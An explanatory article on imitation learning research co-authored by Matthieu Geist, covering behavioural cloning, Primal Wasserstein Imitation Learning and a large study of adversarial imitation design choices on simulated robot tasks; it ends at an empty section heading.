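# Matthieu Geist's Research on Imitation Learning: Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning and the Studies of Adversarial Imitation

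## Learning from demonstrations when no reward is given

Imitation learning trains an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment, from examples of good behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the more familiar approach, needs a reward, which is a number that scores each step the agent takes. The reward is easy to write down for chess (+1 for a win), but nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving, though most drivers can demonstrate it. A careless formula also does harm, because an agent will maximise it as written, sometimes in ways its writer never intended.

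Matthieu Geist, a professor of applied mathematics at the University of Lorraine in France, co-authored three papers on this problem that appeared at conferences in 2021. According to RLVS's *Matthieu Geist*, a biography page from a virtual school on reinforcement learning, he completed his PhD in Metz in 2009, joined Lorraine as a full professor in September 2017 and went on secondment to Google Brain in Paris in September 2018. He later worked at Cohere, a company that builds language models. He is now on leave from Lorraine and is principal scientist at the Earth Species Project, which applies machine learning to animal communication, according to its staff page, Earth Species Project's *Matthieu Geist*. He was interested in demonstrations before he went to Google, and the publication list ML Anthology's *Geist, Matthieu* has papers on recovering rewards from expert behaviour from 2012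 onwards, including "Learning from Demonstrations: Is It Worth Estimating a Reward Function?" from 2013.

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, asked whether one could compute a reward directly from the demonstrations, without training a second network. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, examined which of more than 50 design choices affect the results of a popular family of methods in which the agent learns to fool a classifier. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied how to choose a method's settings when the reward that would rank them is unavailable, a problem that anyone seriously using these methods will face. Dadashi, Hussenot, Geist and Olivier Pietquin worked on all three papers. Geist is third of four authors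 on the first, seventh of ten on the second and thirteenth of fourteen on the third, so the findings belong to the teams.

### A robot that must walk

In one example task, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. At each step, its *state* is a list of 17 numbers describing the position and motion of its body. Its *action* is a list of six numbers, one torque for each joint. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the action. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls.

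If the task has a reward, here mostly forward speed, the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training algorithms often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. The *environment return* is the undiscounted sum under the task's own reward function. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return.

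In imitation learning, the learner never sees the reward. It is given a few demonstrations, each a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions, from which it must learn a policy that would obtain about as much of that reward as the expert does.

### Copying actions, and how errors compound

The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The agent does not need to interact with the environment during training.

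The clone's mistakes can compound when it starts to walk. Suppose it picks a wrong action one time in a thousand in the states that the expert visited. It would average one mistake per thousand steps if it stayed in those states, but a wrong torque can tip the body into a lean that the expert never showed. The clone has no training data for that lean, so its next action is likely to be wrong too, and the lean gets worse.

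A small calculation gives a feeling for the size of the effect. Let ε be the error rate on the expert's states and T the number of steps, and assume the worst: after its first mistake the clone never finds its way back and gets every later step wrong. The chance that it has slipped by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and adding these chances over all T steps gives the expected number of mistakes. With ε = 0.001:

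| Steps in the episode (T) | Mistakes if steps were independent (Tε) | Mistakes if the clone never recovers | General upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A 1,000-step episode is five times as long as a 200-step one but has nearly twenty times as many mistakes. The bound in the last column comes from a theorem that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. The bound cannot be improved in general, because in some tasks a clone's mistakes do grow with the square of the episode length.

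The total loss depends heavily on whether mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues define u as the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A policy with error rate ε on the states *it* visits then loses at most uTε over an episode of T steps, which grows only in proportion to T as long as u stays small. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for that low error rate directly by running the current policy, having the expert label the states it reaches, adding those labels to the data and training again. This works, but it needs an expert to be available throughout training, and the three 2021 papers assume a fixed set of recordings.

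In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed that the quadratic growth is partly an artefact of how the clone is trained and analysed. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more when it gives less probability to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, they proved that the shortfall grows at most linearly with episode length, and not at all if the reward is rescaled to keep an episode's total within a fixed range. The proof assumes that the class of policies considered contains the expert's own. They also cloned an expert on the two-legged walker with episodes of different lengths, and the rescaled shortfall did not depend on the length.

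*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a negative result relevant to robots. It constructs control problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with episode length, even though the system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe but would fail to imitate the expert, while copying the expert would destabilise one of the two systems. The result applies to any algorithm that learns such an imitator from expert data alone. The exponential error can be avoided, for example, with policies that commit to several actions at a time or with demonstrations that spread widely enough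 over the possible states.

These two results are compatible. The guarantees for cloning require estimating the expert's choices in a very strict sense, which is feasible for a choice among discrete moves but, as Simchowitz and colleagues show, infeasible for real-valued torques. Their theorem concerns worst cases, however, and the walker may be a more forgiving system than the ones they built. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that continuous control requires changing the form of the policy or how data is collected, because a better learning procedure on the same recordings will not remove the problem.

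### Matching where the expert goes

Another way to add information that the recordings lack is to let the agent practise in the environment. It still sees no reward, but it can find out where its own actions lead. The agent then tries to match the expert's *state-action distribution*, which describes how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, instead of the expert's individual actions. For a single episode of T steps, Dadashi and colleagues define this distribution by giving each visited pair a weight of 1/T.

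*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) explains why an imitator should match the expert's distribution of state-action pairs, with later visits counting for less. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's reward times how often the policy visits it, discounted in the same way. Two policies with the same distribution therefore earn the same return under every reward that depends on state and action, including the task's unspecified reward. Each distribution is also produced by only one policy.

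In the leaning robot example, cloning scores the policy only on the expert's states, so the lean never enters the training objective. If an agent trained to match distributions starts to lean, it will spend the rest of its episode in state-action pairs the expert never visited, and it is penalized for all of them. Training therefore pushes it to avoid the lean or learn to recover from it.

The older approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal and then trains an agent on that reward. Ho and Ermon proved that, with no restriction on the reward, these two steps together return a policy with exactly the expert's state-action distribution. Recovering a reward and matching a distribution are therefore closely related problems, and one can work on the second directly.

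Exact matching is useless in practice, however, because a few recordings cover only a tiny part of a large state space. An agent that copied their distribution exactly would have to avoid every state missing from them. Imitation learning therefore needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so that an agent can be rewarded for coming close. Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL) measures how far the mass of one distribution must be moved to match the other, while adversarial imitation learning uses a classifier, called the discriminator, trained to tell the two apart.

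Ho and Ermon reported that their method needed about as many environment steps as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward. That is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a physical robot, which can wear out or break.

### The benchmark tasks

The three papers use mostly the same test environments. Five are locomotion tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard environments, and run in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner), Hopper (a single leg), Walker2d (the walking robot above), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Llinares-Lopez and colleagues, 2022), which Geist co-wrote, lists the sizes of four of these tasks, along with the returns of a random policy and of the expert that Orsini and colleagues used.

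| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action | Random policy's return | Expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −282 | 8,770 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 18 | 2,798 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1.6 | 4,118 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 123 | 5,637 |

Because returns differ so much in scale between tasks, Orsini et al. and Hussenot et al. rescale them so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1 on each task. A walker with a return of 2,060 would score 0.5. Raw returns can mislead in other ways too. Dadashi et al. note that some earlier work counted a return of 5,000 on Humanoid as solving the task, although a robot can reach it by standing still.

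The other group is Adroit, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated hand with five fingers. The hand turns a pen to a target orientation in *pen*, opens a door in *door*, and drives in a nail in *hammer*. Hussenot and colleagues add a fourth task, moving an object to a target location. The hand is harder to control than most of the walkers, with 24 numbers in each action on the door task. Adroit also comes with human demonstrations, and Dadashi and colleagues used 25 of door opening, recorded in virtual reality. The demonstrations for the locomotion tasks are all synthetic. The researchers trained an agent on the task's reward and then recorded it as the expert.

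Each of these tasks therefore has a reward, which the experimenters hide from the imitating agent and use for scoring. This makes methods easy to compare, but researchers wouldn't have that reward to measure performance on a real imitation problem.

### Why keep one step in 20

Dadashi et al. and Orsini et al. both subsample their demonstrations, keeping one state-action pair in every 20. This reduces a full locomotion episode of 1,000 steps to 50 pairs, about the size of the trajectories that Ho and Ermon used. Dadashi et al. say they do this to simulate a shortage of data, so that behavioral cloning drifts off course and falls short of the expert. Orsini et al. say they follow prior work and want to make the tasks harder.

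Thinning the demonstrations probably hurts cloning more than the other methods. Neighbouring steps in a smooth walk are similar, so dropping 95% of them loses less than 95% of the information, but cloning has only the remaining pairs to learn from. Those 50 pairs are still spread over the whole walk, so a method that matches distributions can estimate roughly where the expert spent its time, and the agent can learn the rest by practising.

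Recordings of demonstrations are expensive to make, so there seems to be little reason to discard most of one outside a benchmark. Hussenot and colleagues also saw little practical justification for doing so and used full recordings. When they chose settings using the true reward, behavioral cloning came close to the expert or beat it on almost all of their tasks.

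## Computing a reward directly from the demonstrations

Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL) rewards the agent at each step according to how close that step is to the expert's recorded steps. The demonstrations and a formula for the distance between two state-action pairs determine this reward before training begins. Dadashi and colleagues therefore say the reward is derived "offline", although the agent still has to practise in the environment.

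### Piles of earth and holes

Picture each of the agent's T state-action pairs in an episode as a pile of earth with mass 1/T, and each of the D expert pairs as a hole with room for 1/D. Both sides add up to 1. A *coupling* is a plan for moving the earth, in which θ[i, j] is the amount that goes from pile i to hole j. Every pile must empty and every hole must fill, so the entries for pile i add up to 1/T and those for hole j to 1/D. Carrying one unit of mass costs the distance d between the two pairs, and the *1-Wasserstein distance* is the cost of the cheapest plan:

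W = min over θ of Σᵢ Σⱼ θ[i, j] · d(agent pair i, expert pair j)

The word "primal" refers to this search over plans. An equivalent "dual" form searches over test functions. Methods that use the dual form usually train a network against the agent to find the test function, and Dadashi and colleagues wanted to avoid this adversarial training.

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), gives an example of why this measure suits imitation. If all of one distribution is at a point x and all of the other is at a different point y, the Wasserstein distance between them is the distance from x to y. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure that compares probabilities point by point, is infinite however close x and y are. This difference matters most early in training, when the agent rarely visits the expert's states.

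### Matching each step as it happens

Suppose the expert passes through the positions 0, 3 and 7 on a line and the agent visits 0, 4 and 2, leaving actions aside. Each agent position is matched with exactly one expert position. The best coupling matches the agent's 0, 4 and 2 with the expert's 0, 7 and 3, for a total distance of 4. If the agent had gone from 4 to 7 instead of 2, the best coupling would have matched its 4 with the expert's 3. The best coupling, and therefore the distance assigned to each step, is known only when the episode ends. This is awkward for an agent that learns during the episode, especially if the episode is long.

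PWIL instead uses a *greedy coupling*, which sends each pile to the nearest hole that still has room and never revises the choice. In the table, c is the distance times the mass of 1/3, and the reward is exp(−c).

| Agent's state | Greedy partner | Distance | Reward | Best partner | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.72 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.19 | 3 | 1 |
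| Total | | 6 | 1.91 | | 4 |

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of any plan that empties every pile and fills every hole. The greedy plan does both, so its cost is an upper bound on that distance. An agent that reduces the greedy cost to zero has matched the recordings exactly.

The full algorithm also handles unequal numbers of steps. At the start of each episode, it copies the expert pairs and gives each a weight of 1/D. When the agent acts, its new pair receives weight 1/T, and the algorithm finds the nearest expert pair still in the copy. If the agent's weight is at least as large as the expert pair's, the algorithm adds the expert pair's weight times the distance to the cost c, deletes that expert pair and repeats the process with the next nearest pair and the agent's remaining weight. Otherwise, it assigns all the agent's remaining weight to that expert pair and reduces the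 expert pair's weight by the same amount. It then converts c into a reward for the learner. With one thinned demonstration of 50 pairs and an episode of 1,000 steps, the algorithm matches each expert pair to 20 agent steps before deleting it.

The reward in the locomotion experiments is

r = α exp(−β T c / √(|S| + |A|)), with α = β = 5,

where |S| and |A| are how many numbers the state and the action contain. The distance is Euclidean, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Multiplying c by T gives the average distance to the matched expert pairs, and the square root corrects for the number of coordinates. A step that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation in every coordinate earns about 3.0 out of a possible 5. One that is off by a full standard deviation earns 0.03, so the reward is close to zero except quite near the demonstrations.

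The reward is quick to compute. Each step takes on the order of (|S| + |A|)D + D²/T operations, mostly to measure the distance to every expert pair. For the two-legged walker with one thinned demonstration, that is a little over a thousand operations. Solving for the best coupling exactly takes on the order of N³ log N operations for N points on each side, according to Zhu and colleagues.

### Why expert states run out

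An agent that stays at 0 in the example above receives penalties of 0, 3 and 7, because the expert point at 0 is used up after the first step. If the agent could reuse expert points, it would collect the maximum reward for standing still. A walking robot could similarly hold one pose from the expert's stride.

Dadashi and colleagues tested this with a variant, PWIL-support, in which expert pairs are never used up. Its returns fell significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They conclude that using up expert pairs is indispensable for recovering the expert's behaviour, but a result on three of six tasks doesn't support so strong a claim. On Hopper, for example, using them up may matter less because the robot is hard to keep upright in any way other than the expert's.

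### Results against an adversarial rival

The experiments covered the five locomotion tasks and Reacher, a 50-step task in which a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The researchers gave the agent 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations and trained it with ten random seeds for one million environment steps, or 2.5 million on Humanoid. The agent used D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict their return. D4PG learns from a memory of past steps. Before training, the researchers filled this memory with 50,000 expert pairs, many of them repeats, and gave each pair the maximum reward.

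The main baseline was Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), an adversarial method from 2018 that also reuses past steps. PWIL reached a higher final return on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the two were about level on Walker2d, and DAC did better on Reacher. DAC learned faster on HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. "Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" argues that tuning DAC's classifier also takes environment steps, which a learning curve doesn't count. This is fair, but PWIL was tuned too.

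PWIL's most striking result was on Humanoid, where it scored more than 7,000 on average with a single thinned demonstration, and the robot ran instead of merely standing. DAC's published settings did poorly there, so the researchers gave it 11 demonstrations and tried all 729 combinations of three values for each of six hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as learning rates). Seven of these runs averaged above 1,000 after 2.5 million steps. This is good evidence that DAC was hard to tune on Humanoid, but weaker evidence about adversarial imitation as a whole, because the search covered one implementation within a fixed grid.

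Three more ablations changed one part of PWIL while keeping its hyperparameters:

| Change | Effect on final return |
|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean distance, without dividing by standard deviations | Significant drop on every task but Hopper |
| No expert pairs in the memory at the start | Drop, significant on Walker2d and Ant |
| States only, without the expert's actions | Non-trivial behaviour on all tasks |

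The states-only version also starts with an empty replay memory, because the learner can't use expert data that lacks actions. Its results therefore reflect both the removal of actions from the reward and the empty memory.

### Opening a door from images

PWIL needs a distance, and comparing camera images pixel by pixel gives a poor one. For the door-opening task, Dadashi and colleagues first trained a network to turn each image into 32 numbers, using the 25 human demonstrations without their actions. The training method, Temporal Cycle-Consistency, aligns videos of the same task so that frames from the same stage receive similar numbers. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their 32 numbers.

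After 1.5 million training steps, the agent consistently opened the door, even though the door's position changed in every episode and copying one fixed path would not have been enough. The experiment included no other method for comparison, and the authors call it a proof of concept.

The researchers also ended each episode when the door opened. PWIL's reward is always positive, which by itself encourages an agent to prolong an episode. To counter this, they treated the final state as one in which the expert stays. That state then has a large weight in the expert's distribution, and the agent earns more reward by reaching it early.

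### Two hyperparameters and a distance

Dadashi and colleagues say that their reward needs little tuning because it has only two hyperparameters, α and β. This is true of the reward formula, since they tried only the values 1, 5 and 10 for each and one choice worked for all six tasks. The underlying learner has many more hyperparameters. They searched four values for each of its two learning rates, four for its update interval and three for its exploration noise, which makes 192 combinations. DAC's learner needs such settings too, so the tuning PWIL avoids is that of the classifier's architecture, regularisation and learning rate.

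Results also depended on the learning algorithm. When the researchers replaced D4PG with SAC or TD3, two other actor-critic algorithms, both reached expert-like returns on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher. On Walker2d, some seeds came close to the expert and others did badly. TD3 also needed a different amount of expert data in its memory depending on the task. The researchers had tuned these versions only minimally, which may partly explain the weaker results. For the door task, they switched to SAC, changed β to 1 and dropped the correction for the number of coordinates.

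The choice of distance is a larger assumption than either number. Removing the division by standard deviations hurt performance on five of six tasks. Yan, Schwing and Wang, in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, call the metric crucial to the performance of Wasserstein-based methods and learn one from data. Someone with a new robot would have to find a suitable distance without a reward to check it against.

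### How loose is the greedy bound?

Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, object that the error of the greedy coupling is "difficult to quantify", and that it is therefore unclear how far PWIL inherits the theoretical properties of optimal transport. In the worked example, the greedy total is 50% above the optimal total, and no theorem in the PWIL paper bounds this error.

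Dadashi and colleagues computed both the greedy cost and the true Wasserstein distance during training with 11 demonstrations, and found the bound "empirically tight". PWIL's agents ended closer to the expert than DAC's on four of the six tasks, equally close on HalfCheetah and further away on Reacher. These results address the practical concern for the agents they trained, but not the theoretical one.

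Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) ran a second test in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*. Their method, OOPS, computes a nearly optimal coupling after each episode with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which smooths the problem slightly to make it faster to solve. Replacing this coupling with PWIL's greedy one reduced the return by 45% on HalfCheetah, 19% on Humanoid, 15% on Hopper, 8% on Walker2d and less than 1% on Ant.

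A looser bound probably isn't the whole explanation. The same researchers also tried a network simplex solver, a standard method for exact transport. It lost 34% on Humanoid, more than the greedy coupling did, and 11% on Hopper. With little smoothing, the couplings reported for Sinkhorn had lower objective values than this solver's, which would be impossible if the solver had reached the exact minimum, so at least one of the two had presumably stopped early. Each figure is an average over only five seeds.

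### A reward that depends on the past

The greedy coupling also makes the reward for a step depend on everything the agent did earlier in the episode, a drawback that Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the agent earned 0.19 at position 2 because it had already used up the expert's 3. If it had visited 2 before 4, it would have earned 0.72 there, and the greedy plan would have been the best one. The learner receives the current state, action and reward but no list of the remaining expert pairs, so it can't distinguish this variation from noise.

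Waiting until the episode ends doesn't remove the problem. Papagiannis and Li note that under their coupling, the same state-action pair can still receive very different rewards in different episodes, which can make training difficult.

Neither kind of coupling checks the order of events. An agent that visited 7, 3 and 0 would receive no penalty, even though it ran the demonstration backwards. In locomotion, the state includes velocities, which rules out most such reversals. Manipulation tasks are more vulnerable to errors of order. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated arm to put a basketball in a basket, with rewards from an optimal coupling of video frames. The arm swept the ball away and moved its empty gripper to the basket, because most of the later frames then resembled the demonstration. When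 given only the first part of the demonstration, it soon learned to grasp the ball. They therefore start with a low discount factor, so that early steps matter most, and raise it as the agent learns to follow more of the demonstration. This method beat the existing methods they tested on all nine of their manipulation tasks.

### Later transport-based rewards

Papagiannis and Li's Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL) replaces the greedy coupling with a Sinkhorn coupling and learns the distance by training a network against the agent, which brings back the adversarial training that PWIL avoids. SIL also learns only from newly collected episodes. It uses about 50,000 steps per iteration for 250 iterations, or 12.5 million steps, compared with one million for PWIL. Papagiannis and Li compare SIL with behavioural cloning and two adversarial methods, but not with PWIL.

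Chang and colleagues did compare all three, without expert actions. These are their results after a million steps with one demonstration, as fractions of the expert's return. DDPG is the older algorithm that PWIL's learner builds on.

| Task | SIL | PWIL, states only | OOPS with DDPG | OOPS with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
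| HalfCheetah | −0.17 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Ant | −0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

OOPS is clearly ahead, and its results show that a learner with a memory can wait until the end of a 1,000-step episode for its rewards. This weakens the original case for the greedy coupling. However, the comparison puts PWIL at a disadvantage because it leaves out the expert's actions, which PWIL normally uses, and stops training on Humanoid at one million steps instead of 2.5 million. On Humanoid, OOPS with DDPG does no better than PWIL, so the choice of learner may account for most of OOPS's lead there. PWIL's near-zero score on HalfCheetah is also hard to reconcile with the non-trivial behaviour that Dadashi and colleagues reported there from states alone. On Walker2d, with ten demonstrations, PWIL's agent ended closer to the expert in Wasserstein distance than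 OOPS's agent but earned a lower return.

Other researchers have applied the idea to recorded data and real robots. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses couplings to label existing recordings with rewards, then trains an agent on them without further interaction with the environment. Because the episodes are already complete, the method does not need to match greedily, but it keeps an exponential squashing function based on PWIL's. With one demonstration, its total score over nine locomotion datasets was 685.5, against 692.4 for the same learner with the true rewards. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) combines a Sinkhorn reward with behavioural cloning. On 14 manipulation tasks with a real arm, one human demonstration and an hour of practice gave a 90.1% success rate, against 36.1% for cloning alone. The study compared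 its method mainly with DAC and Sinkhorn matching, so it provides little evidence about the greedy version.

PWIL is still used as a baseline, as in *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026), which tested it without expert actions on four simulated tasks, including a humanoid driven by 152 muscles. On the humanoid, every method that learned by trial and error alone, including PWIL and OOPS, performed far below the expert. FOCUS came close to the expert by also using the simulator's derivatives, which measure how a small change in an action would change the outcome. When the researchers trained on FOCUS's reward without those derivatives, returns fell on all four tasks. The difficulty may therefore lie more in the trial-and-error search than in the reward, though the researchers caution that this test changed the whole learning algorithm. FOCUS needs a simulator that can supply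 these derivatives, which a physical robot can't provide.

*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) uses transport to teach skills to simulated humanoids, but it updates its reward model after each round of practice, so it lacks the fixed reward that made PWIL simple. Zhu and colleagues class PWIL as a greedy approximation that avoids adversarial training but has a history-dependent reward. They identify a poor choice of distance and weak alignment in time as the main causes of misleading rewards in transport-based imitation generally.

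## Training against a discriminator

PWIL fixes its reward formula before the agent starts to practise. In adversarial imitation learning, the reward changes along with the agent. A second network, the discriminator, takes a state-action pair and outputs D, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy and stores the steps in a memory.
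2. The discriminator trains on a batch of expert pairs and a batch of agent pairs, which pushes D up on the first and down on the second.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn a reward that rises with D.

A perfect discriminator would set D to the expert's share of visits to each pair. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the agent, D is 0.75 there. Once the two distributions match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance.

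Ho and Ermon introduced this loop as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). They proved that, apart from an optional bonus for randomness in the policy, it minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Each policy update used 50,000 fresh steps, and most locomotion tasks took 500 updates, or 25 million steps.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) cut the number of steps by a factor of about ten with *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC), which trains both the policy and the discriminator on stored steps from earlier policies. Strictly, the discriminator's training should weight each old step by how likely the current policy is to take it. These weights are hard to estimate, and DAC worked well without them.

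### More than 500,000 agents

By 2021, researchers had proposed many variations on this loop, usually changing several things at once. Orsini and colleagues put many of these variations into one configurable program and tried them in random combinations on ten tasks. Five were the locomotion tasks and one was pen, all with synthetic demonstrations. The other four were door and hammer, each counted once with synthetic demonstrations and once with human ones. Each task had 11 demonstrations.

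The researchers first ran a wide sweep of 12,083 random settings for each task. They then removed the clearly poor values and drew 25,334 settings per task from what remained. Most of their conclusions rest on this second sweep. They ran a third sweep of 7,991 settings per task to study compute requirements. They trained about 454,000 agents across the three sweeps, and smaller experiments brought the total above 500,000.

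To compare choices, Geist and his coauthors evaluated each agent ten times during training and averaged its returns, rescaled so that 0 is a random policy's return and 1 is the demonstrators' average. A setting therefore scores higher if its agents reach the same level sooner.

For each option, such as a particular reward function, they report the 95th percentile of the scores of all settings that used it. A random setting has a 95% chance of scoring below this level, so the chance that 13 random settings all do is 0.95^13, or about 51%, and the best of 13 will beat it roughly half the time. The figure therefore approximates the score someone would get from a small random search if they could use the true return to choose the best setting.

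If two settings interact, changing one while holding the other fixed can make a good option look bad. Varying all the settings at once guards against this common error.

### Three rewards from one classifier

There are several ways to turn D into a reward. GAIL uses −ln(1 − D). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a variant from 2017, uses ln D − ln(1 − D). Orsini and colleagues also tried ln D alone.

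| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so they all encourage the agent to resemble the expert. But *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that they lead to different goals. With an ideal discriminator, the AIRL reward minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's distribution to the expert's. That divergence becomes infinite if the agent does anything the expert never does, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum.

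Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed a fourth reward, FAIRL, which minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the other direction. It equals −h·e^h, where h is the AIRL reward, and reaches about −455 at D = 0.99. It performed so much worse than the others in the wide sweep that Orsini and colleagues dropped it. They suspect the exponential caused the poor performance, because capping large rewards helped FAIRL considerably.

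### When a longer episode wins by default

The signs in the table matter when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose a poor walker has D = 0.1 at every step. Under −ln(1 − D), staying up for 100 steps gives a total reward of 10.5 and falling after 20 gives 2.1, so the agent is rewarded for staying upright even if it looks nothing like the expert. Under ln D, the totals are −230 and −46, so falling early is better. The AIRL reward also favours falling early at this value of D. The incentive to fall is a problem at the start of training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert.

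Kostrikov and colleagues call the first effect a survival bias. They trained an agent on Hopper with the reward −ln(1 − D) and fixed D at 0.5 for every pair, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The agent still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from its demonstrations.

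The same bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In another of their examples, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. Suppose the agent steps back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The ideal discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 0 for the step back and 2/3 for the final step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 2.44 with the detour and 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

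DAC deals with this by adding an *absorbing state*. When an episode ends because the robot fell or finished the task, the agent moves to this state and stays there, and the discriminator learns a value of D for it as for any other state. DAC treats the expert's episodes the same way. If D is 0.1 in the absorbing state too, the 20-step and 100-step episodes both continue to receive the same reward per step, so length no longer matters. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state doesn't appear in the demonstrations, so D drops there and falling reduces the agent's total reward. D rises there if the expert finishes early, which gives the agent an incentive to finish.

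In the large study, episode length varied on five of the ten tasks, and longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. Without the absorbing state, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these five tasks, but adding the state removed this advantage. The AIRL reward then did best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, ln D was only marginally worse, and −ln(1 − D) fell behind on Humanoid and pen.

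Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, got a different result. They used the absorbing state in every experiment and still found that −ln(1 − D) worked far better than the AIRL reward. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, the one task in which the agent can't end an episode early. This suggests that episode length still somewhat influenced their comparison, and that the absorbing state may not fully remove the bias in every implementation.

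Falls may also help explain why adversarial imitation can work with so few demonstrations. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied simplified tasks with finitely many states, in which a wrong action leads to a bad state that the agent can't leave. They proved that one adversarial method loses at most a constant amount of return on these tasks, however long the episode. When the agent reaches a state missing from the demonstrations, it can find the right action by trying to match the expert's later states. But they also proved that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to episode length in other tasks, where states have no connection to one another.

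### Settings that mattered, and some that didn't

Whether and how to normalise observations often mattered more than the choice of reward or learning algorithm. Normalising shifts and rescales each number in the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It helped considerably on some tasks and hurt on others. Neither statistics from the demonstrations nor statistics from the agent's own experience worked consistently better, so someone with a new task would have to try the options.

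The results for learning algorithms were clearer. SAC, TD3 and D4PG, which all reuse old steps, performed about equally well. PPO, which relies almost entirely on fresh steps, needed many more of them. Keeping everything in the memory usually worked best. A larger critic (the network that predicts returns) helped significantly, while the size of the policy network made little difference.

Although Ho and Ermon had expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning significantly, Orsini and colleagues found a very small gain on most tasks. The cloned policy performs well at first, but the critic and discriminator start with random weights, and updates based on them quickly make the policy worse.

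Adding expert steps to the learner's memory helped only very slightly, and on Humanoid even one expert step for every 256 agent steps significantly hurt performance. PWIL, in contrast, did worse on some tasks without expert steps in its memory. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can overfit to the demonstrations and reward expert steps too highly. This explanation would fit both results, since PWIL has no discriminator.

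### Holding the discriminator back

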